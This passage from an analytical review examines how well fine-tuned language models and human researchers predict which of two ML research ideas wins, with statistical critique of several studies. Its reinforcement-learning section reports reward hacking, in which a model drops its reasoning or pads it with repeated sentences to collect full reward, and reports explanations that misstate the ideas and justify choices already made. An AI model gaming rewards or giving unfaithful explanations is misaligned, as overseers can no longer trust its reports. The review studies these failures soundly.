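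In the simplest version the model reads the goal $g$ and the two ideas $h_A$ and $h_B$, and outputs only the label $y$ of the winner. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model gives the winner a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. At 90% it falls to 0.11, and at 10% it rises to 2.30, so being confident and wrong costs the most.

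Each pair of ideas appears twice in the training data, once in each order, with the label swapped to match. A model that chooses by position alone is therefore wrong on exactly half of its training examples, and the loss pushes it towards choosing the same idea in both orders.

Qwen3-8B reached 77.1% strict accuracy this way, up from 20.1% before training. GPT-5 scored 61.1% off the shelf at its highest reasoning setting. The trained model scored 70.9% on the "hard" pairs, where the two methods are about one standard deviation apart, 85.6% on the medium pairs and 84.6% on the easy ones. GPT-5 did no better as the gap between the methods grew.

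Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on the same training data, with strict accuracy rising from 30.0% to 56.5%. This was mainly because it answered only 70% of pairs consistently after training, compared with 94% for Qwen3-8B. On the pairs each model answered consistently, Llama was right 81% of the time and Qwen3-8B 82%. Llama's consistent pairs were probably somewhat easier, so the two models may not be quite equal on the rest. Still, strict accuracy alone exaggerates how much less Llama learned about which methods win. Inconsistent answers could also explain GPT-3.5's 53.7%.

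Mule and colleagues say their result shows that this task doesn't require a frontier model, which seems right for their own test. The result doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model judges research better than GPT-5, because the smaller model had about ten thousand labelled examples of this exact question and GPT-5 had none.

### Can prompting catch up?

Putting examples in the prompt takes less compute than training a model on them. Mule and colleagues gave GPT-5 three solved pairs, one from each difficulty group, before asking each question. Its score at the highest reasoning setting fell from 61.1% to 60.4%. This is a weak test, because the same three pairs preceded every question and three examples can't convey much about what tends to work in a field. A prompt with several hundred solved pairs, or with the past pairs most similar to each question, would have been a better test.

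More reasoning helped GPT-5 slightly, raising its score from 57.7% at the low setting to 61.1% at the high one. It also raised untrained Qwen3-8B's score by about five points. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no built-in reasoning mode, scored almost three points lower when prompted to think step by step.

These comparisons are already dated, since the newest off-the-shelf models in the two studies are o3 and GPT-5. Bansal and colleagues have since tested much stronger models on a different task, predicting the new score after a change to a working program. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the score change right for 82% of ideas, GPT-6 Astra for 76%, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, for 69%.

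That 82% is not directly comparable to the trained predictors' 77%. The models in this test saw the code for each change, and each idea modified one existing program instead of proposing a new method. Half of the ideas came from prompts asking for a change that would worsen the score, and some of those are probably easy to spot. The models also didn't have to answer in two orders, so random guessing would get about half of the directions right.

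The result on reasoning is more useful here. Bansal and colleagues measured how closely predicted changes tracked real ones with $R^2$, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect straight line. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but did little for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If reasoning now improves the strongest models' forecasts, it might also make better training material than GPT-4.1's reasoning did, so that experiment should be repeated with a current model.

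### Models that explain themselves

Mule and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3-8B to write an explanation before the label, because a label alone gives a researcher nothing to check. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The reward for a response is

$$R = \underbrace{\pm\, 3}_{\text{right winner?}} \; \underbrace{\pm\, 0.5}_{\text{reasoning section?}} \; \underbrace{\pm\, 0.5}_{\text{answer line?}}$$

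so it runs from −4 to +4. The two smaller terms check only that the response has a marked section for reasoning and a line with the answer. For each question the model writes four responses, and the training compares each one with the average of the four. If three pick the right winner and one doesn't, all in the right format, the rewards are 4, 4, 4 and −2, with an average of 2.5. The training then makes the first three responses somewhat more likely and the fourth a lot less likely. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

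This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, or whether there is any. When Mule and colleagues applied it directly to the untrained model, the responses grew very long after about 23,000 steps and the rewards collapsed. Then the responses shrank to nine tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rewards recovered. The model received the full reward without any reasoning. When they added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, the model began repeating the same three or four sentences before its answer.

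To avoid this, they first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning, so that it would start out writing proper explanations. One set was the GPT-5 reasoning. The other came from papers that had reported results for both methods of a pair and explained why one did better, but they found such explanations for only 170 training pairs. Fine-tuning on these 170 pairs alone gave 37.5%, and reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs then raised it to 71.4%.

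They did this with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which differ in how they scale the rewards and handle long responses. Both ended at 71.4%, but the model's explanations stayed long and coherent with DAPO and shrank during training with Dr. GRPO, often to a single sentence. With Dr. GRPO, the reason given for a choice was sometimes that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

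The model's explanations are coherent, but they can misdescribe the ideas being compared. One printed example compares two ways of training an image classifier when some of the labels are wrong. In the first, two networks train side by side, and each picks the examples that the other should learn from, dropping more of the suspicious ones as training goes on. The second keeps all the examples and corrects for the known pattern of labelling mistakes. The model picked the right winner, but it argued that the first method learns from all the data throughout training while the second learns only from the clean data, which is close to the opposite of how the two methods were described.

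Another example compares a method that shrinks a large language model with one that adds small trainable modules to a model. The coherent model treated the second method as the large model that the first one shrinks, cited a figure (15% of the training data) that isn't in the description, and picked the wrong winner. The version that pads its responses got the pair right after repeating a phrase about a mixture-of-experts model over and over.

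One pair is weak evidence, but the overall scores support the same conclusion. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 72.7%, slightly more than the coherent model, and the model that gives no explanation did best. Both of the coherent model's printed explanations begin by naming the winner, so the rest reads as a defence of a choice already made.

*Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, a conference abstract on the same dataset with the same scores, presents these explanations as a reason for trust and calls such models "transparent filters enabling oversight". The evidence doesn't support that yet. Mule and colleagues don't report testing it directly by editing an explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. Until somebody does, a lab can't safely use the explanations to decide which predictions to believe. A lab that threw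 out every prediction with a bad explanation would have lost the correct answer about the wrong labels.

### Other people's pairs and other fields

Mule and colleagues also tested these models on the conference pairs from Wen and colleagues and on their own 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. The figures below are strict accuracies in percent, and every row but the last is a version of Qwen3-8B.

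| Training | Hard | Medium | Easy | All leaderboard pairs | Conference pairs | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no reasoning | 18.4 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Labels only | 70.9 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement only | 69.4 | 75.0 | 83.5 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Paper explanations, then DAPO | 64.6 | 79.2 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 61.8 | 48.4 |
| Paper explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 66.2 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 67.5 | 49.1 |
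| GPT-5 explanations, then DAPO | 65.8 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 56.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 off the shelf, high reasoning | 61.9 | 61.3 | 56.0 | 61.1 | not tested | 46.0 |

Mule and colleagues' best score on the conference pairs is 67.49%, the highest of five trained versions, the worst of which scored 56.5%. They point out that their best model beats GPT-4.1 with retrieval by 16 points, but that version of GPT-4.1 had no training on the task. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 77%, about ten points higher. Some gap is to be expected, since Wen and colleagues trained on pairs of the same kind as their test pairs and also used retrieval.

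The June 2024 split guards against GPT-4.1 having seen the test results in training, but Qwen3-8B came out in 2025 and Alibaba hasn't published its training cut-off. Its training data may include some of the papers behind the test pairs, and the leaderboards it was trained on may cover the same months. The transfer result is therefore good evidence that the training helps beyond leaderboards, but weaker evidence that the model can predict future results.

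In other fields the trained models did about as well as GPT-5, with scores mostly between 46% and 49%. A three-point lead on 705 pairs could easily be luck. When Mule and colleagues had the models rank all the methods on these leaderboards, the trained models and GPT-5 answered roughly 80% of the comparisons consistently. If that rate holds for the test pairs, guessing would score 40%, not far below the models' scores, and the models were right on between 55% and 61% of the pairs they answered consistently. That is far below 82%, but still useful to a lab with many ideas and little computing time.

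On the 52 pairs where every paper dates from 2025 or later, the best trained model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25. Mule and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from training rather than memory. They may be right, but a difference of five pairs is too small to show it.

The table also shows why the two 77% scores, one from each group, are a coincidence. Wen and colleagues tested a large model with retrieval on pairs where at least one method was newer than the model's training text, and many pairs had close scores. Mule and colleagues tested a small model without retrieval on pairs from the same years as its training data, after removing all the close pairs. The small model scored 77.1% on its own test but 63.4% on nearly the same test as the large one. Neither group has reported the large model's score on the leaderboard pairs.

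### Why does training help so much?

A trained model answers more consistently when the order changes, which accounts for much of the rise in Qwen3-8B's strict accuracy. But its accuracy averaged over both orders also rose, from 56% to about 80%, a gain far too large for consistency alone to explain.

The model's probabilities support this. Mule and colleagues averaged them over the two orders, which removes most of the effect of position, and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. Always saying 50% gets 0.25, and lower is better. Untrained Qwen3-8B got 0.251, so its probabilities were worth no more than a permanent shrug, and the trained one got 0.168. (The trained model's confidence is still a poor guide to its accuracy. The average gap between the two rose from 9 to 14 percentage points with training.)

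In other fields, nearly all of the gain in strict accuracy comes from more consistent answers across the two orders. For the model trained on labels, strict accuracy rose from 3.6% to 45.7%, but accuracy averaged over both orders, calculated from the consistency rates in the ranking exercise, rose only from about 51% to 56%.

Wen and colleagues don't report how consistent GPT-4.1's answers were before and after training. Greater consistency alone could have raised its accuracy from 51% to 77% only if the untrained model was consistent on at most two-thirds of the pairs, and if training made it as accurate on the pairs where it used to change its answer as it was on the rest. That is possible but seems unlikely.

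Training may also help by giving the model new knowledge about machine learning, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The 6,000 labels that Wen and colleagues used contain at most 6,000 bits, and GPT-4.1 had probably already been trained on many of the papers they came from. The exception is knowledge about particular methods. A popular baseline appears in many papers, usually as the losing method, so the older method in a test pair could easily have appeared in the training pairs too. The model may have learned to predict that it will lose.

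Wen and colleagues prefer the explanation that training draws out an ability the model already had. This fits the fact that the labels contain little information and that GPT-4.1 gained much more than GPT-3.5. But the same evidence fits the less impressive explanation that the model uses what it already knows to recognise patterns in which papers get published.

The simplest such regularity is that newer methods tend to win. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer method won 55% of pairs and the older one won 21%. In the remaining 24%, both methods came from the same year. A rule that always picks the newer method, and makes one random choice for each same-year pair, would have a strict accuracy of about 67%. This is higher than GPT-5's accuracy, and the rule requires no understanding of the methods. The models aren't given dates, but they can often guess a method's age from its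 parts.

This rule would also do better on pairs with bigger gaps, as the trained models do. Among training pairs from different years, the newer method won 73% of the hard pairs, 80% of the medium and 82% of the easy. The rule would help less in the other fields, where all the results date from 2024 or later and the methods in a pair are more often of similar age. The trained models' scores did drop in those fields, although an unfamiliar field would also lower them.

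The label-trained Qwen3-8B scored ten points higher than this rule would, so it must have learned something else too, which could be real judgement or subtler patterns in published papers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that their own system relies on such patterns. More published pairs of the same kind won't settle the question, because a pattern that holds in the training papers will usually hold in the test papers too.

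## How machine learning researchers do on the same question

Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to read descriptions of paired ideas and pick the idea that would perform better, then compared their answers with those of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system. They write in their abstract that the system "beats human experts by a large margin". Its accuracy was 64.4% against the researchers' 48.9%, a difference of seven idea pairs.

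### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs

Most of the researchers Wen and colleagues recruited worked on language processing, so the pairs came from five topics in that field: long inputs, alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), reasoning, agents and efficient language models. Each topic had 6 to 12 pairs, for a total of 45, and five researchers answered every pair in their topic.

For each pair, the researchers first noted whether they had already read about either idea, then picked a winner and wrote down a reason. An answer took 9.1 minutes on average, and the researchers' times ranged from 4.5 to 15 minutes. Wen and colleagues discarded three of the 225 answers because the researcher had read about both ideas, which left 222.

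Seventeen of the 25 researchers had published on their assigned topic, and the others had read a lot about it. The group averaged 18.6 papers, 1,274 citations and an h-index of 8.9 (an h-index of 9 means nine papers with at least nine citations each). These averages make the group look more senior than it was. One person had 14,378 citations, about 45% of the total, while the other 24 averaged about 730 and the least-cited had 14.

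The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Who answered | Right, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the researchers | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |

A majority vote is normally right more often than the individual voters. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 68% of the time. A majority that is right only 49% of the time suggests that the individuals were close to guessing, made the same mistakes, or both.

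The researchers shared some opinions. On average, they agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the 75.8% agreement on paper decisions at NeurIPS in 2021. But each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The 75.1% figure implies that any two researchers agreed with each other on between 55% and 63% of pairs of ideas, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin flips. The majority view was right only half the time.

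### How big is the lead?

If the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be

$$0.644 - 0.489 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.644 \times 0.356}{45} + \frac{0.489 \times 0.511}{45}} = 0.156 \pm 0.202,$$

or about −5 to +36 percentage points. The system could be slightly worse than the researchers' majority, or it could be enormously better.

The samples aren't independent, because the system and the researchers answered the same 45 pairs. A paired analysis would ignore the pairs where both were right or both were wrong. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the system got right and $c$ the number that only the majority got right. The scores imply that $b - c = 7$, but Wen and colleagues don't report $b$ or $c$, and the strength of the evidence depends on them. The standard test asks how often a fair coin would split $b + c$ pairs at least that unevenly:

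| Only the system right | Only the majority right | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 15 | 8 | 21% |

The lead is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level only if the majority got at most one of the system's 16 wrong answers right. That would be surprising, because a majority that was guessing would get about eight of them right (the last row). A paired analysis would probably not make the lead significant unless the researchers and the system tended to fail on the same pairs.

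The best researchers' 60%, two pairs below the system's score, is even harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues call it a ceiling for human performance, but they chose the best researcher on each of the five topics using the same pairs that they then scored. With about nine pairs per topic, luck matters a lot. If five people flipped coins on nine pairs, the best of them would average 6.2 right answers, or 69%. The researchers' 60% is lower, perhaps because their answers overlapped and so varied less than coin flips would. It is therefore not evidence that any of the 25 could do the task better than chance. It isn't a ceiling either, because a better researcher, or the same one with more time, might well score higher.

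### Was it a fair contest?

The 45 pairs may have been unusually hard, either because language-processing pairs are harder than the rest or because somebody chose hard ones. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset in their introduction, but their description of the sampling mentions only the topics. The system scored 77% on the full test set. On a random sample of 45 pairs from that set, it would get 29 or fewer right only about 4% of the time.

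The choice of pairs affects the gap between the system's score and the researchers'. Pairs that are hard for both would bring both scores closer to chance and shrink the gap, while pairs that are hard for people in particular, such as those where the losing method has the more impressive mathematics, would widen it. In either case, the system's 77% is not comparable to the researchers' 48.9%, because the 77% includes another 1,540 pairs that the researchers never saw.

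The scoring was stricter for the system, which had to pick the right winner with the two ideas in either order, while a researcher answered each pair once. If the system's answer changed with the order on three of the 45 pairs, averaging over the two orders would give it another one and a half right answers. Its real lead may therefore be slightly more than seven pairs.

The rule for discarding answers also favoured the researchers, because they could answer if they had read about only one of the two ideas. Both scores in a pair come from a single paper, so a researcher who had read the newer method's paper could have already seen the result.

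However, the system was much better prepared than the researchers. It had trained on 6,000 pairs with the answers attached, while the researchers apparently had no practice pairs. The system could learn from the labels that new methods usually win in published comparisons. A researcher who judged each method purely on its merits would have had no reason to use that pattern, though feedback on even fifty practice pairs might have changed that. Off-the-shelf GPT-4.1, which also had no practice, would have been a more natural comparison for the researchers, but Wen and colleagues don't report its score on these 45 pairs.

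The system also had its literature search, and Wen and colleagues don't mention giving the researchers a similar tool. The search improved untrained GPT-4.1's score, so it might have helped the researchers too. Nine minutes is barely enough time to read two technical descriptions and write a reason, let alone look up the ablations in five related papers.

The researchers also had little financial reason to think hard about their answers. They received a flat \$50 for each topic they completed, or roughly \$37 an hour, with no bonus for being right.

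### Would more time help?

Some evidence on this comes from TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety proposals for which Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The four first scored alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements while being recorded, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, so agreement reached through discussion within a pair didn't count.

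After discussion, the researchers' agreement over all judgements fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. It rose only among judgements they marked as strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten points. Among judgements of medium confidence, agreement fell from 49% to 42%. The rise from 53% to 68% compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it, so it doesn't measure the effect of discussion. Discussion may have helped the researchers work out which of their opinions to trust.

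In 17% of the disagreements in the recordings, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time to read the proposal and search the literature could resolve many of these. The largest category, at 23%, was different expectations about results, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which wouldn't matter if the question were only which method scores higher. More time would probably help somewhat on Wen and colleagues' question, but the hardest disagreements are about how well an idea will work, which is what the researchers are trying to predict.

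TASTE's labels record preferences, so if most safety researchers overrate some kind of project, a model that also overrates it will score well. This is a concern because the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study also agreed with each other more often than chance, but were right only half the time.

It also makes the comparison with models less informative. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers match the labels 77% of the time, while Fable 5, the best model they tested, matched them 60% of the time. But the task is to predict what another safety researcher will prefer, which safety researchers ought to be good at. Some of the models' errors were also specific to the set-up. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

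### Ratings before and after execution

The execution study by Si and colleagues comes closer to testing expert judgement against results. After researchers had built the 43 ideas, 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table sets their average scores out of 10 beside the earlier ratings of the proposals:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
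|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' leads before execution were all statistically significant, unlike the human ideas' leads afterwards. A lab that had used the pre-execution ratings to choose what to build would have chosen the AI ideas and gained nothing by being selective.

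The reviewers' average effectiveness rating for the human ideas was almost exactly right, so they were too optimistic only about the ideas from a language model. This may be because the AI proposals included more than anyone could deliver in three months. Six of them included human evaluation of the outputs, which the researchers who built them replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had singled out such a plan, involving native speakers of several languages, as a potential major contribution. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues removed those six ideas, so this explains only a small part of it.

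These ratings are a poor measure of forecasting ability, because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. That is a sensible way to review a proposal, but Wen and colleagues asked whether the experiments would succeed. The later reviewers also marked projects down for missing baselines, high computing costs and badly chosen metrics, so some of the fall in scores had nothing to do with whether the method worked.

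### Experts in other fields

Researchers in neighbouring fields have asked experts to predict results outright. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) covers A/B tests, in which a company shows different users two versions of a web page and measures which does better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, so pooling their answers didn't help there either. The paper also cites Kohavi's survey of more than 200 practitioners, who guessed the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average score was 2.3. Since these practitioners did badly even with a prize on offer, flat pay is a less likely explanation for Wen and colleagues' result.

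Predicting clicks is a different skill from predicting benchmark scores, and researchers understand neural networks better than anyone understands how button colours affect clicks. Still, near-chance accuracy among experienced people is not an anomaly.

In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, experts got about 20% of the questions right, and models got between 14% and 26%. More encouragingly, the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Their accuracy was about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without running the experiment and about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

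If machine learning researchers also know when their predictions are likely to be right, a lab could rely on their judgement for the pairs they feel sure about and run the experiment for the rest, even though their average accuracy is 49%. The strongly confident judgements in TASTE give some support for this self-knowledge, although they measure only agreement. Wen and colleagues collected a winner and a reason for each pair, but they don't report asking how confident the researchers were.

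### What would settle it

The fine-tuned system is probably better at picking the winners of published comparisons than researchers who spend nine minutes on each pair. It led by seven pairs out of 45, and the scoring rule, if anything, understated that lead. But "a large margin" is much too strong a description of it, and nobody has tested researchers who had an afternoon, a search engine and some practice.

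Beating researchers at this task also wouldn't show that models judge research better in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about scientific advances made after their training cut-offs. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time, which is worse than always answering no.

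GPT-4.1 is also an old model now. Current models might easily beat researchers without fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tested five current models, but had no human comparison group.

A decisive comparison would first need more pairs. If the system's true lead is 15.6 points and its mistakes are unrelated to the researchers', a paired test needs about 160 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. For a lead of 10 points, it needs nearly 400. At nine minutes per answer and five researchers per pair, 400 pairs would take about 300 hours and cost around \$11,000 at Wen and colleagues' rate, about as much as executing four ideas. Giving researchers an hour per answer would raise the cost to about \$73,000. Using two researchers per pair would cut that by more than half and still be enough to estimate how well individuals predict.

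The pairs should be a random sample from papers that came out after the model's cut-off and that the researchers haven't read. The researchers and the model should get the same practice pairs with answers and the same search tool, limited to papers from before the cut-off. Researchers should give a probability for each pair and earn more for accurate ones. To control for order, half the researchers could see each pair in one order and half in the other, and the model could be scored on its average over both orders. Anyone who wants to report a best researcher should use half of the pairs to choose that person and the other half to score them.

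The comparison also needs a baseline that always picks the newer method. If this baseline beat the researchers too, the system's lead over them would be weak evidence of good judgement. The results should also include how many pairs only the system got right and how many only the researchers got right. If the two fail on different pairs, a lab that has both could gain by combining their predictions.

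An easier start would be to show researchers the 288 ideas that Bansal and colleagues have already released. Most have a measured result, and a researcher could judge a single code change fairly quickly. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and some of the small score changes are probably noise that no forecaster could predict. But each run was limited to 15 minutes, so repeating them would take little compute. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each for their own benchmark to estimate how much error even a perfect forecaster would make.

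## Checking for superficial cues

A superficial cue is a feature that can point to the winner without showing why the method works, such as age, length or mathematical style. If the newer method won 80% of the pairs in a test set, a rule that always picked the newer method would score 80% without anyone reading either description. That is slightly more than the 77% scored by Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system.

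A stress test splits the pairs by whether the cue points to the winner or the loser and compares the predictor's accuracy on the two groups. If $a_w$ is its accuracy where the newer method wins and $a_l$ its accuracy where the newer method loses, its overall accuracy is $0.8\,a_w + 0.2\,a_l$. Very different predictors can get the same total:

| Predictor | Newer method wins | Newer method loses | Overall |
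|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores age | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Leans on age | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Always picks the newer method | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Overall accuracy doesn't separate these three, but the second column of figures does.

Image classifiers also rely on superficial cues. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), models trained on pictures whose texture predicted the label did well on similar pictures but often failed when texture and label conflicted. The failures depended on how reliably texture predicted the label early in training. A predictor of research outcomes trains on pairs of methods in which the newer one usually wins, so there is good reason to check whether it relies on which method is newer.

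### Age, length and famous laboratories

Wen and colleagues designed three tests around biases they thought human experts might have. To test for the effect of age, they divided their test set into pairs where the newer idea won, pairs where the older idea won, and pairs published within three months of each other. They report that accuracy was not sensitive to age. This is the best evidence for their system, because a rule that always picked the newer idea would get every pair in the second group wrong.

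To check whether length was a cue, they split the pairs by whether the winning idea had the longer description. They found a slight bias towards longer ideas, but the system could still recognize long, complicated ideas that didn't work.

In the third test, Wen and colleagues added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. A system that relied on famous names would have switched to the losing ideas, but accuracy held up. This test is probably easy to pass, because the added names have little to do with what the system learned from its training pairs.

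Changing a cue while keeping everything else fixed is still the cleaner design. Pairs in which the older method wins may differ from the others in many ways besides age, and any of these could affect accuracy. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) avoided this problem by attaching made-up dates to unchanged texts. GPT-4o had to choose between two answers to the same question, for 100 questions. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Both shifts were smaller when the models compared short stories. The reasons the models gave for their choices never mentioned the labels.

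Neither model had any training on research outcomes, and 1950 is an extreme date for an answer on an internet forum. But the experiment would be easy to repeat with research ideas, by giving two descriptions false dates and then swapping the dates. This would show directly whether a predictor responds to an idea's stated age.

### When the more mathematical idea loses

Wen and colleagues also compared their system with the researchers on pairs where the more mathematically complex idea performed worse. They report that the mathematics often misled the researchers but not the system.

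This fits the common suspicion that reviewers are too impressed by equations. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers answered only 45 pairs and this is a subset of them. If it contained 15 pairs, each one would move the score by almost seven points. The comparison also favors the system, because it includes only pairs where a bias toward mathematical ideas would hurt the researchers. They scored about 49% overall, so if they did badly on these pairs, they must have done better than 49% on the others.

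The full test set allows a larger test of the same cue. The system was right on 79.7% of pairs where the winner relied more on advanced probabilistic and mathematical techniques, and on 73.8% of the rest. It therefore seems to mildly prefer mathematical ideas, but it is far from always picking the more mathematical one.

### An automated search for cues

People can only test the cues they think of, so Wen and colleagues had a language model propose more. They took five random pairs of ideas, put the ones their system chose in one group and the ones it rejected in another, and asked the model how the groups differed. They repeated this 500 times and got 500 proposed cues. One was that the chosen ideas focus more on new model architectures.

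Five pairs are too few to establish anything, so they tested each cue on the whole test set. For every pair, they asked a language model whether the winning idea had more of the feature than the losing one. The pair counted as supported if the answer was yes and unsupported otherwise. They dropped any cue for which fewer than 25% or more than 75% of pairs were supported, which left 289 cues.

| Cues | Number | Accuracy, supported pairs | Accuracy, unsupported pairs |
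|---|---|---|---|
| All | 289 | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| Flagged | 34 | 82.1% | 61.3% |
| Cleared | 255 | 81.1% | 69.4% |

Wen and colleagues flagged a cue if accuracy on its unsupported pairs fell below 62%. Two recurring themes among the flagged cues are that the system prefers more complex ideas and that it prefers ideas specialised for one task or domain.

No single cue on this list explains most of the system's accuracy. If the average cue had pointed to the winner in exactly half of the pairs, a rule based on that cue alone would have scored 50%, and the system would have scored about 75%, the midpoint of 81.3% and 68.5%. The same calculation for the flagged cues gives the system about 72%.

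The search has two weaknesses that may make the system look more robust than it is. First, a pair counts as unsupported even when the two ideas don't differ on the feature. Suppose the cue points to the winner in 60% of pairs, to the loser in 15%, and to neither in 25%. A predictor that follows the cue whenever there is one, and is right on 77% of the other pairs, would be wrong on every pair where the cue points to the loser. But the neutral pairs would raise its score on unsupported pairs to 48%. Second, any mistakes by the model that sorted the pairs would further shrink the gap in accuracy between supported and unsupported pairs.

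The upper limit of 75% is a bigger problem. If the system followed one cue on every pair, that cue would point to the winner in 77% of pairs, because that is how often the system is right. Wen and colleagues would then have discarded the cue before testing it, unless sorting mistakes brought it under the limit. They would also have discarded the always-newer rule from the start of this section. Some limit makes sense, because a feature that nearly every winner has leaves few pairs for comparison. But with 1,585 pairs, a cue that favours the winner 90% of the time still leaves about 158 where it doesn't. Wen and colleagues should have tested the 211 discarded cues separately.

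### Is 62% the right threshold?

Wen and colleagues justify the 62% threshold only by noting that the system's average is 77%, so the threshold allows a 15-point drop. They describe the system as robust to most of the proposed biases because 88% of the cues passed, but that percentage depends heavily on the threshold.

The average unsupported accuracy over all 289 cues is 68.5%, so a threshold of 70% would probably have flagged more than half of them. The flagged cues average 61.3%, so most are just under the cutoff. One flagged cue, a focus on novel conceptual frameworks, had accuracies of 81.6% and 61.2%. An unflagged cue, a focus on architectures and training strategies tailored to particular data, had accuracies of 83.2% and 64.6%. The gaps, 20 and 19 points, seem too similar for only one of these cues to count as a bias.

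Chance can also move a cue across the threshold. The unsupported group has about 400 to 1,200 pairs, so its accuracy has a margin of error of roughly three to five points.

The wording of the cue may matter even more. Two of the proposed cues describe the preferred ideas in almost the same way, as aimed at specific tasks or domains, but accuracy on the unsupported pairs was 62.0% for one and 73.0% for the other. Many of the 289 cues restate a few themes, so they are not separate tests, and whether a theme passes can depend on how the language model phrased it.

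The gap between supported and unsupported accuracy, with a margin of error, would be more informative than a pass mark. The typical cue has a gap of about 13 points, which Wen and colleagues call a slight and potentially justifiable bias. They argue that complex ideas that fail are inherently harder to predict. That may be true, but any forecaster who favours complex ideas will find such pairs hard, so the difficulty doesn't show that the bias is justified. Scores from a second predictor without that preference would help to separate inherent difficulty from bias.

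### What training did to the smaller models

Mule and colleagues ran similar tests on their trained versions of Qwen3-8B. The table gives strict accuracy in percent, with the number of test pairs in each column heading.

| Training | Newer won (482) | Older won (185) | Same year (202) | Longer won (451) | Shorter won (413) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.9 | 69.7 | 65.4 | 78.5 | 75.8 |
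| Reinforcement only | 77.6 | 73.0 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| Paper explanations, then DAPO | 78.2 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 77.4 | 64.7 |
| Paper explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 76.1 | 73.0 | 58.4 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 explanations, then DAPO | 71.6 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 64.9 |

The model trained on labels alone was 15 points more accurate when the newer idea won than when the older one did. It clearly favours newer methods, but it was still right on 70% of the pairs where the older idea won, all of which it would have got wrong by always picking the newer one. Surprisingly, it did worse on pairs from the same year, where age can't bias its choice. Methods from the same year may be more alike and so harder to tell apart. An older method that beats a newer one may also be famous enough for the model to recognise.

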